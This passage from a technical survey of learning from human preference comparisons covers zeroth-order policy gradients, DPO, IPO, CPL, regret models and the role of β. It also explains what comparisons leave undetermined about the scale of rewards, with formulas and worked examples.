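Random changes can find a good setting for two numbers, but a neural network may have thousands or billions of them. Large networks usually learn by following a gradient, which is the direction of change that would increase the average return fastest. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate this direction from comparisons. "Zeroth-order" means that the program only observes outcomes and never calculates a derivative of the return. Each update has five steps:

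1. The program picks a random direction and nudges all the policy's parameters a short distance along it.
2. It runs the current policy and the nudged policy to produce *N* pairs of trajectories.
3. A panel of *M* people votes on each pair.
4. The program converts each vote share into an estimated difference in return and averages these differences over the pairs.
5. If the average favours the nudged policy, the program moves the parameters in the direction of the nudge. Otherwise it moves them the opposite way. A larger difference produces a larger move.

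The conversion from votes to returns relies on a link function, the curve that relates a difference in return to the chance of a preference. In the Bradley-Terry model this is the logistic function σ, and the program applies it in reverse. If a share *p* of the panel prefers the nudged policy's trajectory, the estimated difference is

$$\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A unanimous vote would give an infinite difference, so the program trims extreme vote shares first. It also needs a panel, because one person's vote is always unanimous and doesn't show whether the difference is large or small.

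Suppose 60% of the panel prefers the nudged policy's trajectory in each of two pairs, but only 5% prefers it in a third. The estimated differences are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94, which average −0.71. The program moves away from the nudge, although the nudged policy won two of the three votes.

Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a stationary policy, meaning one where the gradient is close to zero and no small change would help much. Such a policy may still be far worse than the best one, just as a walker who only goes uphill may end up on a minor hill. They consider this the best result available without strong extra assumptions, and their proof covers environments where chance affects what happens next. To bring the squared length of the gradient below ε, the number of human judgements needed is at most on the order of

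$$\frac{d^8 H^3}{\epsilon^5}\log\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and *H* the number of steps in a trajectory. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this bound by more than 250. The real requirement may be much lower, but the bound offers little reassurance for a large network.

The experiment tested a small problem with a very large number of judgements. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with rewards and penalties on some squares, and 40% of its moves went the opposite way to the one it chose. The policy had 100 parameters. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgements per update and a billion over the whole run. The final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for an agent trained on a fitted reward. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the two ranges overlap. The fitted-reward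 agent was also trained with a KL penalty, which the new method did not use and which may have lowered that agent's return.

In a second test, the judges followed a different link function. The new method was given the correct function while its competitors assumed the Bradley-Terry model, and its lead over the fitted reward grew to 0.41. Reducing the panel to 100 judges hardly changed the new method's final return, though its performance fluctuated more during training. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the method may need too many judgements to be practical, and suggest using AI feedback or reusing judgements from earlier updates.

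### Whether the link brings cardinal information back

The link function does bring cardinal information back, because it treats how consistently people choose as a measure of the size of a difference, just as reward fitting does. In the example with three pairs, the size of the third difference determined which way the policy moved.

The program uses the information only to estimate one difference between two nearly identical policies, and discards the estimate after the update. Unlike reward reconstruction, it never builds a reward function that has to be right about all possible behaviour, so the policy has no lasting set of errors to exploit, though a wrong curve would still distort every update.

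Zhang and Ying (2025) removed the curve in *Sign-SZPO*. Their revised method takes a majority vote on whether the nudged policy is better, then moves the policy with or against the nudge by an amount that does not depend on the size of the majority. The method only requires that a higher return makes a preference more likely, with no bias towards either side. They proved that this version also approaches a stationary policy, up to a limit set by how well the judge can tell policies apart.

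That limit shows where cardinal information is still needed. The goal is the highest average return, and in the theory a judge compares two batches of trajectories by their average returns, so the judge must already know whether one disaster outweighs several small gains. Zhang and Ying expect people to be poor at averaging large batches and recommend small ones. But with small batches, the policy that wins more votes may not have the higher average return unless the two policies' average returns differ by enough. Halving the bound on this threshold requires a batch four times as large. Busa-Fekete's group does not face this problem because its goal is to win comparisons, whatever the average return.

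Another option is to ask the judge for the missing information directly. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), the judge gives a confidence score with each preference, and the program gives more weight to confident answers.

To find out how much a wrong link function matters, Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots with judges who followed either the logistic curve or a straight line. Every method that needed a link function assumed the logistic curve. The program ran only one pair of trajectories between updates, and the results are averages over 50 runs:

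| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order, with link | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Zeroth-order, majority vote | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Simple evolutionary search | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Fitted reward | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong curve, the method that uses a link function lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while the majority-vote version lost about 50 on each. Some of the loss may come from the linear judge's answers rather than the wrong assumption, since the evolutionary search uses no link function and still lost more than 400 points on Hopper. That search kept whichever policy the judge preferred, without a race to check the result, so we can't tell from its low scores how the 2014 algorithm would have done.

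The fitted reward's scores are surprisingly low. Zhang and Ying report that training on it left the policy worse than at the start, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward. But when Yu trained the same two kinds of simulated robot with many more comparisons per update, the fitted reward did about as well as methods that used the comparisons alone. The failure may therefore be due more to fitting a reward to so few comparisons than to fitting a reward at all.

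## The case for training the policy on stored comparisons

Ranking policies by comparisons alone requires new judgements at every update, and fitting a reward requires a separate stage of reinforcement learning. Fitting the policy itself to a fixed set of comparisons, still with the Bradley-Terry model, avoids both. Training then resembles ordinary classification, with a pair of answers as each example and the preferred answer as its label.

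DPO trains the policy directly on stored comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the same KL-penalised objective that developers use with a fitted reward, so in theory both methods produce the same policy.

### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and let π<sub>ref</sub> be the reference policy. The goal is to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

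$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

This problem has an exact solution for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an amount that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x) then makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

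Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by turning the formula around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. Putting what remains into the usual penalty for a comparison gives the DPO loss, where *w* is the winning answer and *l* the losing one:

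$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}\right)$$

This is the formula for fitting a reward model, with β times a log-probability ratio in place of the reward. That quantity, the policy's implicit reward, is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

A prompt with only three possible answers shows how the pieces fit together. With β set to 1, the best policy is as follows:

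| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

Each implicit reward is 1.55 lower than the original, but the gaps between answers are the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

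Each training step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely. As in reward fitting, the comparisons that the model gets most confidently wrong have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

### One stage instead of two

With a fitted reward, developers usually train the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Throughout training, the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, and another network often estimates a baseline to keep the updates steady. DPO needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and it can reuse public collections of comparisons. Ideally the reference is the model that wrote the stored answers. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers.

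The most informative experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization" trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the comparisons and the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference policy. It also beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version of PPO didn't use a fitted reward, so errors in one can't explain the result, and PPO must have been worse at the optimisation.

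The advantage was smaller on a more realistic task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4, as the judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. The researchers had barely tuned β, but they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

### Replacing the reward in multi-step control

DPO treats a language model's whole answer as a single choice. A robot, however, makes many choices in a row, the outcome of each depends partly on chance, and the clips that people compare may start in different states.

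Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, handle this with the Q-function, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms already learn. Q(s,a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value *V* of the next state, *s′*, so subtraction recovers the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

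If Q is 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the next state has an expected value of 8, the implicit reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The program adds up these rewards over each clip and adjusts Q until the Bradley-Terry model predicts people's choices well. Between these adjustments, it improves the policy in the usual way.

Adding a positive constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged but raises Q, so estimates of Q can keep growing. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squares of the implicit rewards to prevent this. When they removed the penalty, the average score on one dataset for the simulated robot Hopper fell from 74 to 10.

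Hejna and Sadigh compared the method with a fitted reward on eight datasets of simulated movement, using comparisons made by people. They describe its performance as equal or better on six of the eight, but this counts several near-ties, and its average score was higher on only two. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 instead of 8.2. It also used a fifth fewer parameters than the simple fitted reward, and less than a tenth as many as a method with a large transformer for its reward model. However, the method still requires reinforcement learning, and the implicit reward changes while the policy learns from it, which they found sometimes made training unstable.

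### Preferences that track regret

The preference model so far assumes that people choose the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it departs from the best possible behaviour. In a deterministic environment, regret is the value of the clip's first state minus the total of the clip's rewards and the value of its last state, with both values taken under the best policy.

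Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose between them at random. The best possible total from the start is −10. After the first clip, the robot can still achieve −2 − 8 = −10, so the clip's regret is 0. After the second, it can achieve only −2 − 12 = −14, so the regret is 4. Knox and colleagues use an example with the same returns and regrets, and expect readers to prefer the clip with no regret.

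In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox's group found that regret predicted people's real choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to policies that matched people's wishes more closely.

An action's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Many programs designed to fit a reward assign a number to each step and match the totals to judges' choices. If the judges go by regret, those numbers estimate the optimal advantage instead of the reward.

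Knox and colleagues show that this mistake does little harm if the estimate is exact, because an agent that treats the optimal advantage as a reward has the same best policies as before. They think this helps to explain why reward fitting works as well as it does. An exact estimate also makes the reinforcement-learning stage unnecessary, since the agent could take the action with the highest advantage in each state. An inexact estimate can do more harm when treated as a reward, because its errors may make the total reward around a loop of states positive, and the agent can then gain by repeating the loop.

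Regret and summed reward predict the same choice between two complete answers to the same prompt, because both answers start from the same place and have finished, and adding a given token to a text always has the same result. The distinction matters for short clips of a robot, and it may matter for conversations with several turns.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combine the regret model with a version of reinforcement learning that also values variety in the policy's actions. In this version, the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the best policy's probability for the action:

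$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

Here α is the weight on variety. The method, CPL for short, replaces the advantage in the regret model with this expression. A clip's score is then α times the discounted sum of its actions' log-probabilities, and training makes the preferred clip score higher than the other.

Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and those in another clip 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.72 and 0.10, so the policy implies an 88% probability (0.72/0.82) that a person would prefer the first clip. The calculation needs no reward network or Q-function. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case where each clip lasts one step and both start in the same state.

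Many policies can fit the stored comparisons equally well. Some fit every comparison perfectly but favour actions that appear nowhere in the data, and a robot that takes such actions may end up in situations it has never encountered. CPL therefore gives less weight to the losing clip's score. Among policies that fit equally well, this favours those that make the recorded actions more likely.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL mainly on six simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they recorded 2,500 runs of a policy that succeeded about half the time and cut them into clips of 64 steps. A simulated expert compared the clips by regret. When CPL learned from readings of the robot's state, with only one comparison for every two clips, it beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When it learned from images, with every pair compared, it beat the fitted-reward method on four tasks and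 tied on one. With fewer comparisons, the two methods performed about equally. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the fitted-reward method, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million.

A judge that goes by regret suits a method that assumes regret, although Hejna and colleagues argue that the same comparisons should also help the fitted reward. Their test with human judges is less favourable. It used 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset:

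| Dataset | Fitted reward | Fitted reward with a transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who compared the Walker clips followed fixed rules instead of judging regret. Because there were so few comparisons, they had to train a model of that person's preferences and use it to label many more pairs. The model evaluated whole clips, so CPL still used no reward, but it no longer learned from human judgements alone. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to train policies for safe control.

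### When one answer always wins

None of these methods needs a separate reward network, but they still depend on the size of rewards. In DPO, the reward gap between two answers is β times their log-ratio, which is how far training has moved the logarithm of their odds from its starting value. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is ln 4. The target log-ratio is therefore (ln 4)/β, or about 13.9 when β is 0.1. If A and B began equally likely, A should end up about a million times more likely than B.

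If everyone prefers A, the log-ratio has no target, because the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows and never reaches a minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's best policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on which policy training approaches.

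Stored comparisons often record a unanimous preference, because most pairs receive only one judgement. Even if three people judge a pair and each has an 80% chance of preferring A, all three will choose A about half the time.

Reward reconstruction has the same flaw in theory, since the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the flaw does less damage there because reward networks tend to underfit. Developers regularise these networks, which keeps the gap finite, and the KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward network. Stopping training early helps, but the final policy then depends on when training stops.

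Their own remedy, called IPO, changes what the policy tries to maximise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO in effect values an answer by the logarithm of its odds of beating others, which has no upper limit. IPO uses the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1. The simplest example has two answers that are equally likely at the start, with A always beating B and β set to 0.1:

1. An opponent drawn from the reference policy is A half the time and B half the time. A meeting between identical answers counts as half a win, so A's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. B's is 0.25.
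2. The exact solution from the DPO derivation still applies, with the win rate in place of the reward. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(win rate/β).
3. The log-ratio between A and B is therefore (0.75 − 0.25)/0.1 = 5.
4. The odds are e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148 to 1, which gives A a probability of 99.3%.

Raising β now has the intended effect. A's probability falls to 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10.

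In training, IPO penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio *h* of winner to loser and a fixed target:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Going past the target costs as much as falling short of it. When judges disagree, the targets pull in opposite directions and the policy settles in between. For the same two answers with β at 0.1, the methods aim for these log-ratios:

| Share of judges preferring A | DPO | IPO |
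|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a small experiment with three consistently ranked answers. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every value of β, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β increased. They did not train a language model, so the experiment shows that the flaw exists but not how much it matters in practice.

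IPO limits the reward but keeps it. The win rate acts as the reward in the formula, and β still sets how far a given advantage should move the policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference. Probabilities of 0.74 and 0.005 have a ratio of 148 to 1, and so do 0.0148 and 0.0001, but in the second case almost all the probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

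DPO can also respond too little to the reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO's policy stays uniform regardless of the size of the reward or β. In the same case, a policy trained on a fitted reward with a small β almost never gives the worst answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows a broader problem by proving that the two methods share a best policy only under a condition that the usual derivation leaves implicit. When that condition fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than the one that is best under the KL-penalised goal.

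### What β does in practice

If the loss has no minimum, the size of the final gap depends on β, how fast training proceeds and when it stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, finds that β combines three things developers might want to set separately.

The standard derivation fixes the noise in people's judgements at 1. If the noise can vary, β in the loss is the weight of the KL penalty divided by the noise. Doubling both leaves the loss unchanged, so we cannot tell from the comparisons alone which combination is correct.

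β also affects the size of each training step. When training begins, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio is β/2, so halving β also halves the first step under plain gradient descent. According to the usual interpretation, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. In practice, the steps may be so small that it hardly moves at all.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a language model with 4 billion parameters at several values of β. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token when β was 0.002, but only 0.54 when β was 0.01. At the smallest values the policy stayed close to the reference. He explains the pattern by assuming that training effectively stops once the slope falls below some threshold τ. The log-ratio at that point is

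$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the threshold and the policy never moves. The log-ratio is largest when β is about 4.6τ. Beyond that, a larger β makes the slope flatten sooner, so the policy moves less. In this experiment τ was about 0.0006, so the log-ratio peaks when β is near 0.0028.

This may explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. *Linear-DPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, treats it as regulating the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences. On Kruzhilov's account, increasing β moves the policy further when β is below the peak and less far when β is above it. *The Viscosity of Logic* also reports that two training runs that reached the same final β by different paths produced measurably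 different models.

Developers can't detect any of this from the loss, because it depends only on β multiplied by the log-ratio. Kruzhilov trained two models with almost identical loss curves, one with β at 0.01 and the other with β at 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on a standard test of answer quality differed by about 14 percentage points. He proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but stops β from changing the size of the first step. With the learning rate adjusted to match, this version performed about as well as ordinary DPO, and it lets developers set β and the learning rate separately. Optimisers that adapt their own step size, which are common in practice, hide part of the problem except at very small values of β.

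A value of β that works for one model may not suit another. In *Linear-DPO*, the best setting was 250 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for its larger successor, SDXL. Several methods therefore adjust β during training. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes one, β-DPO, which raises β for batches of comparisons with a large average gap in implicit reward, so that these batches change the policy less. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that nearly all such methods make tuning easier without removing the need for it.

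Other researchers argue that no single β could be right. *SP^2DPO* (2026) points out that a single value treats a serious safety violation and a minor style issue as equally informative. It uses a language model to help set a separate β for each pair. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary across a population, so β becomes a distribution instead of a fixed number. Both methods add information that the comparisons did not record about how much a preference matters.

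## What comparisons leave undetermined about the size of rewards

In February 2026, Choi and colleagues argued that most preference-based methods bring back the scale sensitivity that comparisons had avoided, because they fit a hidden reward and then optimise it. They also warned that the size of a fitted reward is sensitive to changes in the kind of answer it scores.

A fitted reward may get the size of rewards wrong in three ways, which do very different amounts of harm. It may be shifted, so that every step's reward is too high or too low by the same amount. It may be wrongly scaled, so that every difference between rewards is too large or too small by the same factor. Or it may have the wrong shape, so that it stretches some differences more than others.

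### Shift: a constant added to every step

Suppose people compare two clips of a robot, each 50 steps long. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals by 100. The difference between the totals stays the same, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices, and comparing more clips of equal length cannot determine the added constant.

The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, because it changes every policy's return equally. It is also harmless if a language model's whole answer receives a single reward. But it can change which policy is best when the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal should go straight there. If the fitted reward is 2 points too high at each step, the robot gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal.

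*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that, with both simulated and human judges, the model based on summed reward performed catastrophically in some simple test worlds unless the researchers corrected for its inability to identify a constant added to the reward at every step. The regret model avoids this problem because the constant changes which actions are best, and therefore how much regret each clip contains, so researchers can infer the constant from people's choices.

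Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all runs effectively the same length. Their simulated robots' runs would normally end when the robot fell over, but they replaced this ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They did this for another reason, to stop early endings from giving the agent a hint about the task. Comparing runs of different lengths would also help, because adding a constant to the reward at each step would then change the choices that the model predicts. Adding 2 per step, for example, adds 20 to a ten-step run and 24 to a twelve-step run.

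### Scale: large rewards or a consistent judge

The usual form of the Bradley-Terry model hides a number. Written in full, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{s}\right)$$

where *s* is the amount of noise in the judge's answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one and lists *s* = 1 among the assumptions it needs. Without that assumption, only the ratio matters. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 predicts that 73% of answers will favour A, and so does a gap of 10 with noise of 10. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, points out that multiplying the rewards and the noise by any positive constant leaves every choice probability as it was.

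Setting *s* to 1 makes the judge's noise the unit of reward. Suppose two judges both value A over B by 3. The careful judge has noise of 1 and picks A 95% of the time, while the careless judge has noise of 3 and picks A 73% of the time. The fitted gap is 3 for the careful judge and 1 for the careless one, although the true gap is the same for both.

A judge who always prefers A to B pushes the fitted gap between their rewards towards infinity, the flaw in DPO that IPO tries to correct. The classical theory of the Bradley-Terry model includes a condition that excludes this case. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates it: for a fixed set of options, the comparisons determine the fitted rewards up to a constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected. The graph has an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, and it is strongly connected if the arrows lead from every option to every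 other, perhaps through several steps. The condition fails whenever one group of options never loses to the rest.

If each answer appears in only one comparison, every winner is undefeated and the condition fails completely. The gaps then stay finite only because one network scores all the answers and its developers regularise it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, adjusted a penalty on large network weights until the error on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training comparisons. This is a sensible way to prevent overfitting, but it makes the size of the fitted rewards depend partly on a rule of thumb unrelated to how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

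### Shape: the assumed link between gaps and choices

Even with the noise level fixed, the size of each gap depends on the curve that converts choices into rewards. Christiano's group assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. On that assumption nobody can prefer A more than 95% of the time, however good A is, and the same votes imply larger gaps:

| Share preferring A | Gap, usual model | Gap, 10% random answers |
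|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | no limit |

The second model increases the smallest gap in the table by about a tenth and the gap at 94% by nearly two thirds. This can change the best policy even when the judges' answers stay the same. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B and 94% prefer B to C, and the agent can either always produce B or produce A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Compared with always producing B, the gamble gains 0.36 on average from A and loses 0.28 from C under the usual model, so the agent should choose the gamble. Under the model with random answers, it gains 0.41 and loses 0.45, so the agent should always produce B.

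Noise can also vary from pair to pair, for instance when a judge pays more attention to some pairs than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three options in which the usual fit gets even the order wrong. Suppose judges prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62%. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C. The fit ranks B first because B beats C more often than A does, even though judges prefer A to both B and C more often than not.

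The paper also proves, more generally, that if the noise can differ for every pair, any set of rewards that puts the more popular option ahead in each pair can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 then fit just as well as 10, 1 and 0. So the cardinal information in a fitted reward comes from assuming that judges are equally noisy about every pair. Choi's group has its strongest argument here, because neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a better optimiser would show whether the assumption is true.

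### What unlimited comparisons would settle

A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce exactly the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain possible when the data are unlimited. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same policy.

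The results depend on what the judge compares and whether the judge makes mistakes. A "noisy" judge here is one that follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise.

| The judge's task | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
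| Perfect comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order |
| Perfect choices between gambles over complete runs | Scale, shaping, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |

Shaping here means adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and taking it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. This changes the return of every complete run by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

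A noisy judge reveals more about the size of rewards than a perfect one. A perfect judge always prefers the better option, however large or small the gap in reward, but a noisy judge makes fewer mistakes as the gap grows, so the share of mistakes measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair often enough to know the share precisely. They expect real judges to depart from any assumed form.

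They conclude that the uncertainty left by noisy comparisons does no harm when the goal is to find the best policy in the environment where the comparisons came from. Perfect comparisons are not enough when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. A judge can supply the missing information by choosing between gambles, for example by saying whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. The only thing then left unknown about the size of the rewards is their overall scale. Zhang and Ying's theoretical judge, who compares batches of trajectories by their average returns, answers questions of this kind.

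The unreachable steps matter if the fitted reward is used in a new environment. Steps that could never occur during training may be common there, and their fitted rewards will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

If judges do follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons can be nearly as useful as numerical scores. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed collection of *n* trajectories, each with *H* steps and a reward between 0 and 1 per step. When each trajectory has a noisy score for its total reward, their method's shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

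$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where *C* measures how well the collection covers the best policy's behaviour. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With comparisons in place of scores, the bound depends on *H*, *C* and *n* in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

These constants can be large, because large gaps are hard to measure. If A is better than B by 10, the judge picks B about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if the gap is 11, about once in 60,000. Telling the two gaps apart by repeating the question would take tens of thousands of answers about one pair.

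### When the size of a reward changes the policy

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every policy's average return by ten, so the same policy is still best. An error in the overall scale therefore doesn't change the goal of an agent that only maximises average reward, and the criticism of scale sensitivity is too broad on this point.

It does apply once the objective includes something that does not grow with the reward. For language models this is usually the KL penalty. The best policy is then proportional to the reference policy multiplied by exp(*r*/β), so multiplying the reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by it. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy:

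| Reward gap | β | Best policy's probability for the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |

The careful and careless judges had the same values, but the reward gaps fitted to their answers were 3 and 1. With β at 1, training on the careful judge's more consistent answers would therefore produce a more extreme policy. In this example, the policy's probabilities match the judge's percentages.

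Trying several values of β and keeping the best one corrects for the overall scale of the reward. But that value may not suit the next reward model, and it cannot correct an error that varies between prompts. If the fitted reward exaggerates the gaps between responses threefold for medical questions but not for recipes, then whatever the value of β, the policy will move too far from the reference policy on medical questions or not far enough on recipes. DPO has the same problem because its loss combines the same β with the same noise assumption.

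Like the KL penalty, other terms added to the objective can make the reward's scale matter. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a robot planner that learns its reward from comparisons. They accept that comparisons cannot identify the true reward or its scale, and treat the fitted reward as a stand-in that would produce the same preferences. Their planner adds bonuses for trying actions whose effects are uncertain, including a bonus for uncertainty about how the environment will respond. Making the reward ten times larger would make that bonus a tenth as large relative to the reward. They adjust the weights on the bonuses automatically during training, which may offset part of the change.

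### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Scale also affects how fast the policy learns. With two answers, the slope of the average reward with respect to the policy's log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*) times the reward gap, where *p* is the probability of the better answer. When *p* is 0.5, the slope is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.75 for a gap of 3, so the first step of plain gradient ascent is three times as large with the larger gap. Without a KL penalty, both runs have the same best policy, but after a fixed number of steps one may be much closer to it than the other.

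Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, which measures how widely rewards are spread over the answers the current policy is likely to give. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy, so multiplying all rewards by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*².

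They prove that low variance makes learning slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{(average reward variance at the start)}^{-1/3}$$

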